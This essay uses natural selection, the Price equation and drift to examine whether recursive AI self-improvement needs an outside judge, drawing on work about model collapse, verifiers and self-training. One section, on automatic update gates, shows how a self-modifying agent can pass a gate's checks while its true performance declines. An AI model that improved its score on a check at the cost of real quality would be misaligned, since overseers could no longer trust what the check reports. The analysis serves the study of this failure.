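# Can a process improve with nothing to judge value? What natural selection shows

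## What is the dispute, and how does natural selection work?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread or disappear in a population because the organisms that carry them leave more or fewer offspring than others do. Biologists credit it with producing eyes, immune systems and brains. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or helps to build its successor, and the resulting system then does the same with more skill. Many writers on AI hold that a system cannot improve itself unless something outside it judges which changes are better. Evolution seems to be a counterexample, because it looks like a very long run of improvement with no judge.

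### The counterexample argument

As premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Evolution improved organisms.
2. Nothing judged the value of the organisms, or of their traits, while this happened.
3. So improvement does not need a judge.

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, states that evolution produced the human brain with no objective function (a formula that scores success), no designer and no reward model (a network that scores a system's outputs during training). The environment selected organisms, and Zare regards their survival as a physical consequence, not a reward. Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, starts from the same contrast between biological evolution, which has no fitness function, and evolutionary algorithms (programs that breed candidate solutions to a problem), almost all of which depend on one.

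The form of the argument is fine. The claim under attack is universal, and one real exception would refute it. But the exception has to lack the very thing that the claim demands, so "judge" must mean the same in premise 2 as it does in the conclusion. ("Improved" needs watching too, since an organism that leaves more offspring is not obviously better in any other way.)

The dispute dates back to at least 1866. In *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*, a letter to Charles Darwin, Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, complained that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding the theory. One reviewer had insisted that the process needs "the constant watching of an intelligent 'chooser'", and the French philosopher Paul Janet thought it needed "thought & direction". Wallace blamed the metaphor of "selection", which suggests a selector. He proposed Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of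 the fittest" instead, and advised Darwin to personify nature less. Darwin (1866), in *To A. R. Wallace 5 July*, admired the phrase but kept the old term, partly because the new one is awkward as the subject of a verb.

### Four things "judge" can mean

Wallace's opponents argued that natural selection required a mind. Most people who now say that improvement requires a judge don't insist that the judge be a mind, and they differ on what would count as one.

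Some require only outside feedback, meaning anything that affects which changes last and is not controlled by the process proposing them. When a program crashes, for example, the crash is outside feedback to whatever wrote it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) finds that pure closed loops degrade, and leaves open how little external grounding would be enough. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) ask for an independent check, human or not, that can prove the system wrong. A forum post, *the singularity has an eigen limit*, emphasizes causal insulation, arguing that a frozen AI judge that learned from independent data may do better than human raters whose feedback has been heavily shaped by the model's own candidates.

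A fixed criterion is a standard of success that stays the same while the system changes, like the rule for winning at chess. *Subjective functions* (2025) comes close to making a criterion part of the definition of learning, because it distinguishes learning from other kinds of change by improved performance on an objective function. But the paper does not require the criterion to come from outside, and proposes that an agent's own features can define a higher-order objective. So a person can insist on a criterion without caring where it comes from. Feedback from outside, such as the weather, can also arrive with no stable criterion behind it.

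An evaluator, such as a teacher marking essays, represents how good the candidates are and acts on that representation. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop in which an agent edits its own code to produce a variant. The variant joins an archive, and a frozen evaluator scores it on tasks. The program favours agents whose whole line of descendants has scored well, so an edit that helps only later still gets credit. It stores a number representing each variant's worth and uses these numbers to choose the next parent.

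A judge of relevance decides which problems, differences or features matter at all. A chess program can rate positions without deciding whether chess is worth playing. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a page on a York University website, assigns this role to people. It allows that an immediate improvement may need no supervision, but argues that human intelligence appears necessary to set and maintain the standards of coherence, relevance and truth. It relies on William Dembski's claim that searches only redistribute existing information. Requiring human intelligence is a far stronger demand than requiring the independent check that Zenil and colleagues have in mind, although both would say that self-improvement needs something outside the system.

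An argument from evolution might succeed against one of these positions without affecting another. Suppose a drought kills the shallow-rooted plants on a hillside and spares the deep-rooted ones. Nothing on the hillside represents how good a root is, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks improvement requires an evaluator. Someone who thinks it requires only outside feedback can cite the drought as an example, because mutation does not control the rain. Whether the hillside supplies a fixed criterion depends on the rain in later years. It is harder still to say what determined that roots should matter there.

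Zare's own proposal shows how easy it is to confuse the different senses of "judge". It removes reward functions and human evaluators, and lets computational units persist or dissolve according to an energy equation. But Zare grants that this equation is a designed selection criterion, so the proposal still has a judge of another kind.

### Lewontin's three conditions

What, then, does natural selection require? The summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions:

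- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differential reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Heredity: parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

While these conditions hold, the population will change. The list is deliberately short and includes no particular mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. Selection also does not require scarcity. Lewontin points out that it occurs between two bacterial strains in more broth than they can use, provided that they divide at different speeds.

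Natural selection doesn't require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made more RNA, with occasional mistakes, and some of the mistaken copies replicated faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying, which gave it an advantage only when that chemical was present. With the chemical, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute.

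Philosophers have found cases that fit the conditions badly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several. Two variants can leave the same average number of offspring while one reproduces twice as fast, and the population will still evolve. Conversely, a population can meet all three conditions and not change, because selection holds several variants in balance. Lewontin had already noted that when a population is at such a balance because individuals with two different versions of a gene do best, the correlation in fitness between parents and offspring disappears. These cases make an exact definition difficult, but they matter less here, because the disputed conditions and the proposed repairs all concern reproduction and resemblance, and none adds anything that assesses the variants.

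### Fitness, mutation and drift

LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines a type's absolute fitness as the expected number of offspring per individual. Relative fitness is the ratio of that number to a competitor's, and only this ratio affects how the proportions of the two types change. A type that averages 0.9 offspring per individual will displace one that averages 0.6, even as both shrink in number.

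The word "fitness" can mislead readers who come from computing. The fitness function that Sharma finds missing from biology is part of a program. It computes a score for each candidate, and the program uses the scores to select which candidates breed. Biological fitness is a number that biologists assign to reproduction, which happens whether or not anyone measures it. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) write in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that modellers usually assign a short-term fitness to each type and derive the long-term outcome mathematically. They add that no single number captures evolutionary success, even in a very simple model.

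Part of the reason is genetic drift, which is change in the frequency of types through chance in a finite population. Its exact definition is disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift*, but a simple example is a bacterium with a useful new trait that goes down the drain before it divides. Smith and colleagues give the classic result for a single new mutant in a large population of constant size. If its expected number of offspring is 1 + *s*, against 1 for everyone else, and *s* is small, its line escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2*s*. A mutant with a 5% advantage therefore still loses its line early about nine times in ten.

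A mutation is a heritable change in genetic material, often a copying mistake like the ones in Spiegelman's test tubes. Sexual reproduction adds recombination, which shuffles existing variants into new combinations. Neither definition implies that the result will be useful.

### Three parts that can change separately

In its broad use, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "natural selection" covers Darwin's whole cycle, including variation and inheritance. In its narrow use, it covers only the step at which some variants out-reproduce others. The narrow use is more helpful here because it separates three parts of the cycle. The source of variation is whatever produces new variants. The selector is whatever determines which variants persist, whether or not it represents their worth. Inheritance carries the survivors' traits forward.

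An equation due to George Price shows the selector and inheritance coming apart. Let $z_i$ be some trait of individual $i$, such as its height, and $w_i$ its number of offspring. Let $W$ be the average number of offspring, $\Delta Z$ the change in average height over one generation, and $\Delta z_i$ the difference between the average height of individual $i$'s offspring and its own. Then

$$W\,\Delta Z = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i).$$

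The covariance term is positive if taller individuals leave more offspring, and biologists usually read it as the contribution of selection. The other term measures how much offspring differ systematically from their parents. If taller parents have more offspring, but the offspring are shorter than their parents by just enough to cancel the first term, average height stays the same even though selection is occurring.

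The loop that the University of Cambridge page describes has the same parts. The agent that edits its own code is the source of variation. The frozen evaluator, with the rule that picks parents by their scores, is the selector. The archive provides inheritance. Each edit can change the source of variation but not the evaluator. Living things partly share this arrangement. A bacterium's genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair its DNA, so mutations can change the error rate, but they have much less effect on the temperature of the pond.

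### A worked example

Put 1,000 cells of a faster-growing bacterial type into a flask with 99,000 cells of an ordinary type and plenty of broth. Say that in each generation an ordinary cell leaves 2 descendants and a faster one leaves 2.1 on average, which is 5% more. After one generation the flask holds 2,100 faster cells and 198,000 ordinary ones. The odds of picking a faster cell were 1 to 99, and they are now 1.05 to 99. Every further generation multiplies the odds by 1.05 again. LibreTexts derives the general rule, in which the multiplier is the ratio of the two types' fitnesses. After $n$ generations the odds in the flask are

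$$\text{odds}(n) = \frac{1}{99} \times 1.05^{n}.$$

The faster type makes up half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when $1.05^{n} = 99$. That gives $n = \ln 99 / \ln 1.05$, or about 94 generations.

| Generation | Share of the faster type |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 47 | 9% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 141 | 91% |
| 188 | 99% |

The formula leaves out drift. Drift hardly matters with 1,000 carriers, but a population of 1,000 would start with only ten carriers. If each carrier's line independently has a 90% chance of dying out, all ten lines die out about 35% of the time.

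Real advantages can be far larger than 5%. LibreTexts describes a macaque with an HIV-like virus that was given an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. A resistant mutant was still undetectable in week 13, but it made up about 65% of the virus by week 16 and all of it by week 20. If the mutant began as one copy among 150,000 at the start of treatment, and a viral generation lasts a day, its odds must have multiplied by about 1.56 each day.

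No step in the flask compares the two types, and nothing in the cells or the broth records the difference in their growth rates or what it is worth. Each cell takes in broth and divides as fast as its chemistry allows, and these divisions determine the proportions of the two types. According to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, the strength of selection depends only on the growth rate each type has by itself, provided that crowding does not alter the difference between the types and they do not interact. In that case, an experimenter could grow them in separate flasks under the same conditions and use the two counts to work out the ratio they would have reached together.

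## Why would self-improvement need an outside judge?

Most systems that engineers call self-improving get a good deal of outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision, but allows the process to include teacher models, reward models and verifiers (programs or models that check outputs). Zenil and colleagues likewise accept that a system that needs no human labour can still read instruments, run experiments and submit its conjectures to a proof checker. They object to a closed loop, in which the same family of models supplies the training examples, the targets and the judgements.

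### A model that copies itself

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and developers usually train it to give high probability to the text in its training data. Suppose that a new model's training data consist entirely of an old model's output. Write $Q$ for the old model's distribution, meaning the probability it gives to each output, and $R$ for the new model's. The new model's expected loss is the average of $-\log R(x)$ over the old model's outputs, and it splits into two parts:

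$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log R(x) \;=\; -\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x) \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}.$$

The first part, the entropy of $Q$, measures how varied the old model's output is and does not depend on the new model. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $R$ departs from $Q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $R = Q$, so the best possible student of $Q$ is an exact copy of $Q$.

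Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time, but the old model assigns heads a probability of 70%. A successor that also assigns 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the old model's output. A successor that assigns the correct 90% has an average loss of 1.10 bits on the same output, so training on it penalises the correction.

Heredity without selection also produces no change. If every individual leaves the same number of offspring, and offspring match their parents, both terms of Price's equation are zero and the average trait stays the same.

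So improvement needs some target other than the model's present output. The calculation doesn't show that this target must come from outside, and Zenil and colleagues don't claim it must. They say that any objective that moves the successor in a useful direction is part of the learning system and needs its own analysis. Developers have tried several objectives that a model can supply for itself. One rewards the answer the model gives most often when asked the same question many times. Another rewards answers to which the model assigns high probability.

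*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that train a model without outside feedback. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model learns from answers that a program can check.) Performance rose at first and later fell under every method, although small training sets avoided the collapse. The rewards strengthen the model's existing preferences, which helps if its confident answers are mostly right and hurts if they are mostly wrong. A model can therefore improve for a while without outside feedback, presumably by drawing on what it learned earlier from human text. These findings support a case for outside feedback if improvement is to continue, but they give no reason to think it must come from an evaluator, let alone a human one.

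### How much correction is enough?

Zenil and colleagues next let some outside evidence in. Let $P$ be a fixed distribution that stands for the world, and in round $t$ mix a fraction $a_t$ of it into the model:

$$Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1-a_t)\,Q_t.$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error, $Q_t - P$, by $1 - a_t$, so the error after many rounds depends on the product of these factors. The outside share, $a_t$, shrinks toward zero in both of the following schedules. If $a_t = 1/(t+2)$, the factors are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Neighbouring terms cancel, so $1/(t+1)$ of the initial error remains after $t$ rounds. If $a_t = 1/(t+2)^2$, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product after $t$ rounds is $(t+2)/(2(t+1))$, which never falls below one half.

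| Rounds | Error left, $a_t = 1/(t+2)$ | Error left, $a_t = 1/(t+2)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Limit | 0% | 50% |

The shares in the first schedule add up to infinity, while those in the second add up to only about 0.64. A loop can therefore lose all of its initial error even if its share of outside evidence keeps shrinking, as long as the shares add up to infinity. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* credits Zenil with the earlier claim that a loop degenerates if its outside share shrinks towards zero, but Zenil and colleagues now call that kind of formulation too strong.

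Real training has a further problem because a model learns from a finite sample. Suppose each generation draws $N$ outputs from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its own distribution. We can measure diversity by the chance that two random outputs differ. Two draws from the new distribution pick the same one of the $N$ outputs with probability $1/N$, and are then identical. Otherwise, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old distribution. Each generation therefore loses, on average, a fraction $1/N$ of the remaining diversity. With $N = 100$, about 37% remains after 100 generations ($0.99^{100}$), and less than 1% after 500.

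Population geneticists use the same equation for genetic drift. Gilestro (2026) shows in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* that this kind of retraining is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of a population in which chance alone determines who reproduces. Each possible output corresponds to a gene variant, and its probability to the variant's frequency.

Actual neural networks can lose diversity more slowly or faster than the drift equation predicts. The sequence generators that Gilestro trained lost it more slowly because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. An image generator lost diversity faster because it concentrated on its most common outputs. When it trained only on its own images, it went from thirty kinds of output to one within fifteen generations, but with about 10% real data it kept all thirty.

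AI researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported that rare outputs disappear first and quality declines afterwards. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that a loop avoids collapse if it adds new data to the old data instead of replacing the old data. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews this work and notes a complaint that the term has several distinct definitions.

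A newer question is how much real data a loop needs, and biology helps answer it. Gilestro treats verified real examples as immigrants. If $m$ of them enter in each generation and they are a small minority, diversity settles at a fraction $2m/(2m+1)$ of the diversity in the real data. One example per generation preserves two thirds of it and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. Keeping rare items takes many more real examples. An item that turns up once in 10,000 real examples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 10,000, and even then the next round of sampling may lose it.

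These results support outside feedback. The distribution $P$ is not an evaluator, because it assigns no scores, and it acts as a fixed criterion only because the world doesn't change in the model. Drift alone supports even less, because it destroys variety, which living populations regain through mutation without any evaluation. A language model that has lost a rare fact is worse off than those populations, because random changes would make its output more varied without restoring the fact.

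### A closed loop against a checked one

Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules, picked from a catalogue of 11,250, that each generate a string of 0s and 1s. For each rule, the learner saw the first eight digits, which several rules could explain, and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the learner used its current best rule to predict the next digit and accepted the prediction as evidence. In the second version, the experimenters revealed the true digit at a random position. In the third, the learner chose the position where its leading candidate rules disagreed most, and the experimenters revealed the true digit there.

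| Loop | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Rules identified | Average rounds needed (failures count as 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% | 14.7 |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% | 7.3 |
| True digit at a chosen position | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

Guessing would score 50%. In every round, all three loops perfectly fitted the evidence they had accepted, so a check for internal consistency would have passed the closed loop too.

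The comparison is lopsided because two of the loops received new facts and the third received none. No amount of processing can add information about a hidden source (this is the data-processing inequality, which critics have also used to argue against evolution). A learner that accepts its own predictions can never rule out its current guess. The outcome was close to certain before anyone ran the experiment, so the experiment works better as an illustration than as a test.

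The experiment illustrates how little the outside party has to do. The experimenters revealed digits but never rated a rule, so they gave feedback without acting as evaluators. In the most successful version, the learner itself decided which digit was worth asking about. This is some evidence, on a very small scale, against the need for an outside judge of relevance, although people had chosen the task and the catalogue of rules.

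Zenil and colleagues say explicitly that impersonal things can play the outside role. A chess program can generate all of its own games because the rules and the winning condition stay the same whatever the program does. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of how much confidence the model assigns it, and an experiment can contradict a theory. Their general requirement is that "proposals must encounter something they do not control." A drought also meets this requirement. They say it would count strongly against their view if a system kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify while learning only from its own distribution, with no independent evaluation and nothing equivalent to building and testing explicit models.

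On this account, the hard case is a system whose evaluator must also improve. A fixed chess score defines a limited task, but an intelligence explosion (a runaway series of improvements, each making the next easier) would have to preserve some notion of success while the evaluator also changes.

### The limits of automatic gates

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic evaluator could be perfect. They treat an AI agent as a computer program $p$, and an update as replacing $p$ with another program $q$. A gate is a procedure that examines $p$ and $q$, always finishes, and outputs either "accept" or "reject". A perfect gate would accept every improvement and nothing else.

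They prove that no such gate exists, even for a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a perfect gate exists, and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0.
2. Write a program $q$ that runs the gate on the pair $(p, q)$ and then defies the verdict. It outputs 0 if the gate accepts $q$, and 1 if the gate rejects $q$. A classical theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
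3. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and scores no better than $p$, so the gate has accepted a non-improvement.
4. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and beats $p$, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

The gate always finishes, so one of the two errors must occur. The same construction defeats a gate for any score that depends only on what a program does and isn't the same for every program. Moser and colleagues show that several obvious repairs fail. Searching a list of proposals for one improvement, instead of judging each proposal, fails for a similar reason. Having the gate flip coins doesn't help either, because an ordinary program could work through every sequence of flips and compute the odds of acceptance. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The paper comes with a computer-checked version of its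 main theorems in the proof language Lean.

The theorem concerns evaluators, but it gives little support for placing one outside the loop. A test suite that engineers lock away from the system is still a gate, and it is just as imperfect as one that the system runs on itself. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a terminating program, but this leaves open whether the person would do any better.

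The theorem also rules out only perfection, and Moser and colleagues say that self-improvement can still occur. A gate that requires a proof of each improvement never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Natural selection both loses good changes and keeps bad ones, since drift eliminates most mutants with a 5% advantage and can spread harmful ones. Evidently, a process can improve a great deal even when its selector makes both kinds of mistake.

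A time limit restores the guarantee, but only for what a program does within its first $T$ steps. If the gate gives each program at most $T$ steps and checks a fixed number of proposals, it can run them all. The defiant program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, and the gate takes more than $T$ steps.

Moser and colleagues show how much can go wrong beyond that limit. Suppose an agent solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the gate to detect. Each update speeds up one of these answers and makes another wrong.

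| Update | Fast and correct (the gate's score) | Slow and correct | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate correctly measures a higher score at every step, while the agent gets steadily worse. With $2k$ tasks, the gate's score rises from 0 to $k$ as the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$. No program in the sequence needs to model the gate or exploit it deliberately for this to happen.

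This result is awkward for the view that a fixed criterion and a reliable evaluator are enough. The loop has both, and both can sit outside the agent, but nothing in it registers that slow correct answers matter. Of the arguments so far, this one comes closest to supporting a judge of relevance, although the loss would be exposed by a modest remedy that Moser and colleagues recommend, which is to retest from time to time with a longer limit. Someone or something still has to decide that the longer test is the one that counts.

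### Do gains follow the quality of the check?

The mathematics leaves open how much the quality of a check matters in practice. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which surveys 1,250 papers, ranks checks by their reliability:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers.
2. The results of running code, such as tests (though tests that an agent writes for itself tend to share the mistakes in its code).
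3. Learned judges, such as reward models and language models that grade answers.
4. A model's own confidence or consistency.

Across the papers in the survey, systems with more reliable checks tend to show stronger self-improvement. The survey describes this pattern qualitatively and does not measure it. The checks may not be the cause, because proof checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, which may be easier to improve at anyway. Experiments that change only the check are therefore better evidence of whether it matters.

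In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on its own output. The model wrote complete video-game projects, and a program applied a strict check, keeping only those that launched in the game engine without errors. The researchers retrained the model on these projects. Over three rounds, the share of projects that launched without errors, measured on types of game the model had never trained on, rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and finally 42.2%. The researchers then repeated the first round with a lenient check, which accepted 887 of 888 candidates, although only 73 of those would have passed the strict one. With the same number of training examples, the share was 8.6%, about the same as before any retraining.

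A second experiment, on programming problems, measured the effects of accepting wrong solutions and of rejecting correct ones. When every added solution was correct, the model's success rate on new problems rose by 7.4 percentage points, and when half were correct it rose by 3.6. Discarding three quarters of the correct solutions made no measurable difference as long as enough remained, but when a quarter of the added solutions were wrong, the success rate was 1.6 points lower. In a loop like this, a gate can reject most improvements with little loss, which makes the impossibility theorem somewhat less of an obstacle.

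Zhou and colleagues call their launch check "judge-free", and in one sense they are right. The game engine either runs the project or fails to, much as a plant either survives a drought or dies, and the check doesn't measure how good the game is. But people chose to select for projects that launch.

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, found a similar ordering on school mathematics problems. Over five rounds of training on its own solutions, a model that kept only solutions with sound reasoning improved from 80.5% to 91.0% accuracy. Accuracy levelled off when the model kept every solution with a correct final answer, including lucky guesses, and collapsed when it kept solutions without any check.

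The survey bases the bottom of the ranking on an experiment in *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025). Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In each of 144 sequences, a model wrote an answer and revised it over ten iterations. Half of the sequences had no outside input, and the rest had a single check, such as a calculation, at the third iteration. Without outside input, the amount of text that changed from one version to the next fell by 55%, from 0.193 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sequences with a check, it rebounded by 28% after the check.

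*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats DeVilling's experiment as a test of its central thesis and describes the check as restoring forward movement. This overstates the result, because the main measure is edit distance, which records how much a text changed and not whether it got better. A model that had settled on the right answer would also stop editing. DeVilling's more relevant finding is that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or slipped without outside input, but the 28% rebound was in the amount of editing. The models were also small and from 2024, and DeVilling leaves open whether larger models escape the loop.

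Even a good verifier limits how far a model can improve. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied models that retrain on their own output after an outside verifier has filtered it. An image model that began with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits produced much clearer digits after 40 filtered rounds, while unfiltered retraining ruined it. But their analysis of a simple statistical model shows that the learner eventually converges on the verifier's best estimate of the truth. If that estimate is off, the early gains stall or reverse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes the same limit in terms of selection, which removes only the errors the verifier can detect.

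Even an exact check may not produce gains that build on each other. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model was trained on its own solutions to problems, and a program could check those solutions perfectly. On an easier set of problems, the share it could solve within eight attempts rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On a harder set, the share rose by 5.1 points and then 2.8. Zhou and colleagues measured gains that grew from the first round to the second, so the slowdown is not universal.

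These experiments make a good case for outside feedback, and for feedback that seldom approves a bad change. They provide less evidence about the other senses of "judge". Running a program can be a better way to judge changes than using a learned evaluator, so a sophisticated evaluator is not essential. Because each check stayed the same from round to round, the experiments cannot separate the need for outside feedback from the need for a fixed criterion.

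### Choosing what to check

Every check in the ranking takes the task as given. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* argues that better verification cannot close the gap this leaves. A loop can have a reliable check, varied output and stable training, and still keep optimising something that is no longer worth optimising. The survey calls this "frame lock-in" and holds that detecting it requires a vantage point outside the loop's own criteria.

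This is the most direct argument for an outside judge of relevance, but the evidence for it is thin. The survey cites AI agents that reached the right answer in simulated physics while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted. It also cites agents whose records of earlier failures sped up their work but sometimes kept them from trying anything new. These cases show that agents get stuck in a frame, but not that only an outside judge could free them. The survey also identifies no measurement of whether a system carries its method from one frame to the next.

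## What does the selecting in nature, and where does the information come from?

People chose both the tasks and the checks in all of those experiments. The drought on the hillside separated deep-rooted plants from shallow-rooted ones without anyone choosing it. The Price equation is a good starting point for finding what plays the role of a judge in nature, because it accounts for any change in a trait's average, whatever the cause.

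### The Price equation, step by step

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the Price equation for any two collections of things, one of which descends from the other. Let $q_i$ be the share of the ancestors that belong to type $i$, $w_i$ that type's fitness and $z_i$ its trait value, and let $W$ and $Z$ be the average fitness and trait value of the ancestors. Let $q_i'$ be the share of the descendants that come from type $i$, and $z_i'$ the average trait value of those descendants. A mutant descendant counts under its ancestor's type, whatever its own trait value. Because each type contributes descendants in proportion to its fitness, $q_i' = q_i w_i / W$.

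The change in the average trait is the new average minus the old one. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ splits it in two:

$$\Delta Z = \sum_i q_i' z_i' - \sum_i q_i z_i = \sum_i (q_i' - q_i)\,z_i + \sum_i q_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

The first sum is the selection term, in which each type's trait stays at its ancestral value and only the shares change. The second is the transmission term, in which the shares are fixed at their new values and the trait values change. Substituting $q_i w_i/W$ for $q_i'$ turns the first sum into $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)/W$ and the second into $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)/W$. Multiplying through by $W$ gives the form of the equation given earlier.

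For example, a population might have two equally common types. Type A has fitness 1 and a trait value of 0, while type B has fitness 2 and a trait value of 10. The average trait is 5 and the average fitness is 1.5. Type B leaves two descendants for every one that A leaves, so two thirds of the next generation come from B. The covariance of fitness and trait is 2.5, and dividing it by 1.5 gives a selection term of 1.67. The actual change in the average trait also depends on how well B's offspring match their parents.

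| B's offspring | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match their parents | +1.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| Fall short by 1 | +1.67 | −0.67 | 6.00 |
| Fall short by 2.5 | +1.67 | −1.67 | 5.00 |

The transmission term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents on average, including mutation, diet, disease and, in Frank's account, lightning. Biologists can apply the equation again within each group of a population, which separates selection between groups from selection within them.

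No term in the equation stands for value. Its only inputs are counts of offspring and measurements of a trait, which can be anything measurable, including a disease. If people with a tendency to heart failure at eighty had more children than others, the covariance would be positive and the tendency would spread.

The equation has no term for value, but this shows only that evolution can be described without mentioning a judge, not that a judge was absent. In a popular book, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the equation as "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". Frank, who had used the word "tautology" for it earlier, agrees that it is an identity, but argues that rewriting a quantity in another form can reveal relations that were hard to see before. An identity holds whatever the facts are, so this one applies to a dairy herd as well as to a wild population. If a farmer breeds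 only from the best milkers, the farmer's judgement affects how many offspring each cow has, yet the equation still has no term for that judgement.

### Useful traits and their companions

Suppose the organisms have a second trait with the same values as the first, 10 for type B and 0 for type A. Its covariance with fitness is also 2.5, even if it does nothing. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. Organisms that pump blood leave more offspring than organisms that don't, and so do organisms that thump, because they are the same organisms.

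The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini built an attack on evolutionary theory around cases like this. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010), in *What Darwin Got Wrong*, accept that species share ancestors, and doubt only that natural selection explains their traits. Biologists want to say that there was selection *for* pumping, while thumping was a free-rider, meaning a trait that spread because it accompanied a useful one. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs the attack on that claim:

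1. If there was selection for pumping but not for thumping, certain counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened) must be true. For instance, if the two traits had come apart, pumping would have spread and thumping would not.
2. Those counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
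4. There are no such laws.
5. So it is false that there was selection for pumping but not for thumping.

The second premise is close to the claim that evolution needs an evaluator, except that it allows a law to take the evaluator's place. To support it, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini contrast natural selection with breeding. Animals bred for wool or milk often also acquired curly tails, floppy ears or patchy coats, and we can find out which traits the breeders wanted by asking them. In nature, they argue, there is no breeder to ask, and selection depends only on the correlation between traits and fitness, which is the same for both traits when they occur together.

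Critics took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to be denying that one trait rather than the other causes success. In their update for the paperback edition, they call that denial preposterous. They say scientists can separate the two causes by experiment, but natural selection cannot run experiments, look inside an animal or form theories. They object that Darwin's theory gives no mechanism by which a mindless process could be sensitive to the difference.

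Several philosophers replied that causation already makes the difference. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) says there is selection *for* a trait when the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection *of* a trait when its bearers are fitter on average, for whatever reason. With hearts, there was selection of both traits but selection for only one. Sober illustrates the difference with a toy tube containing large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. The tube is divided by discs with holes in them, and the holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay on top. The toy has no mind, yet it sorts the balls by size and not by colour, because only size determines whether a ball fits through a hole.

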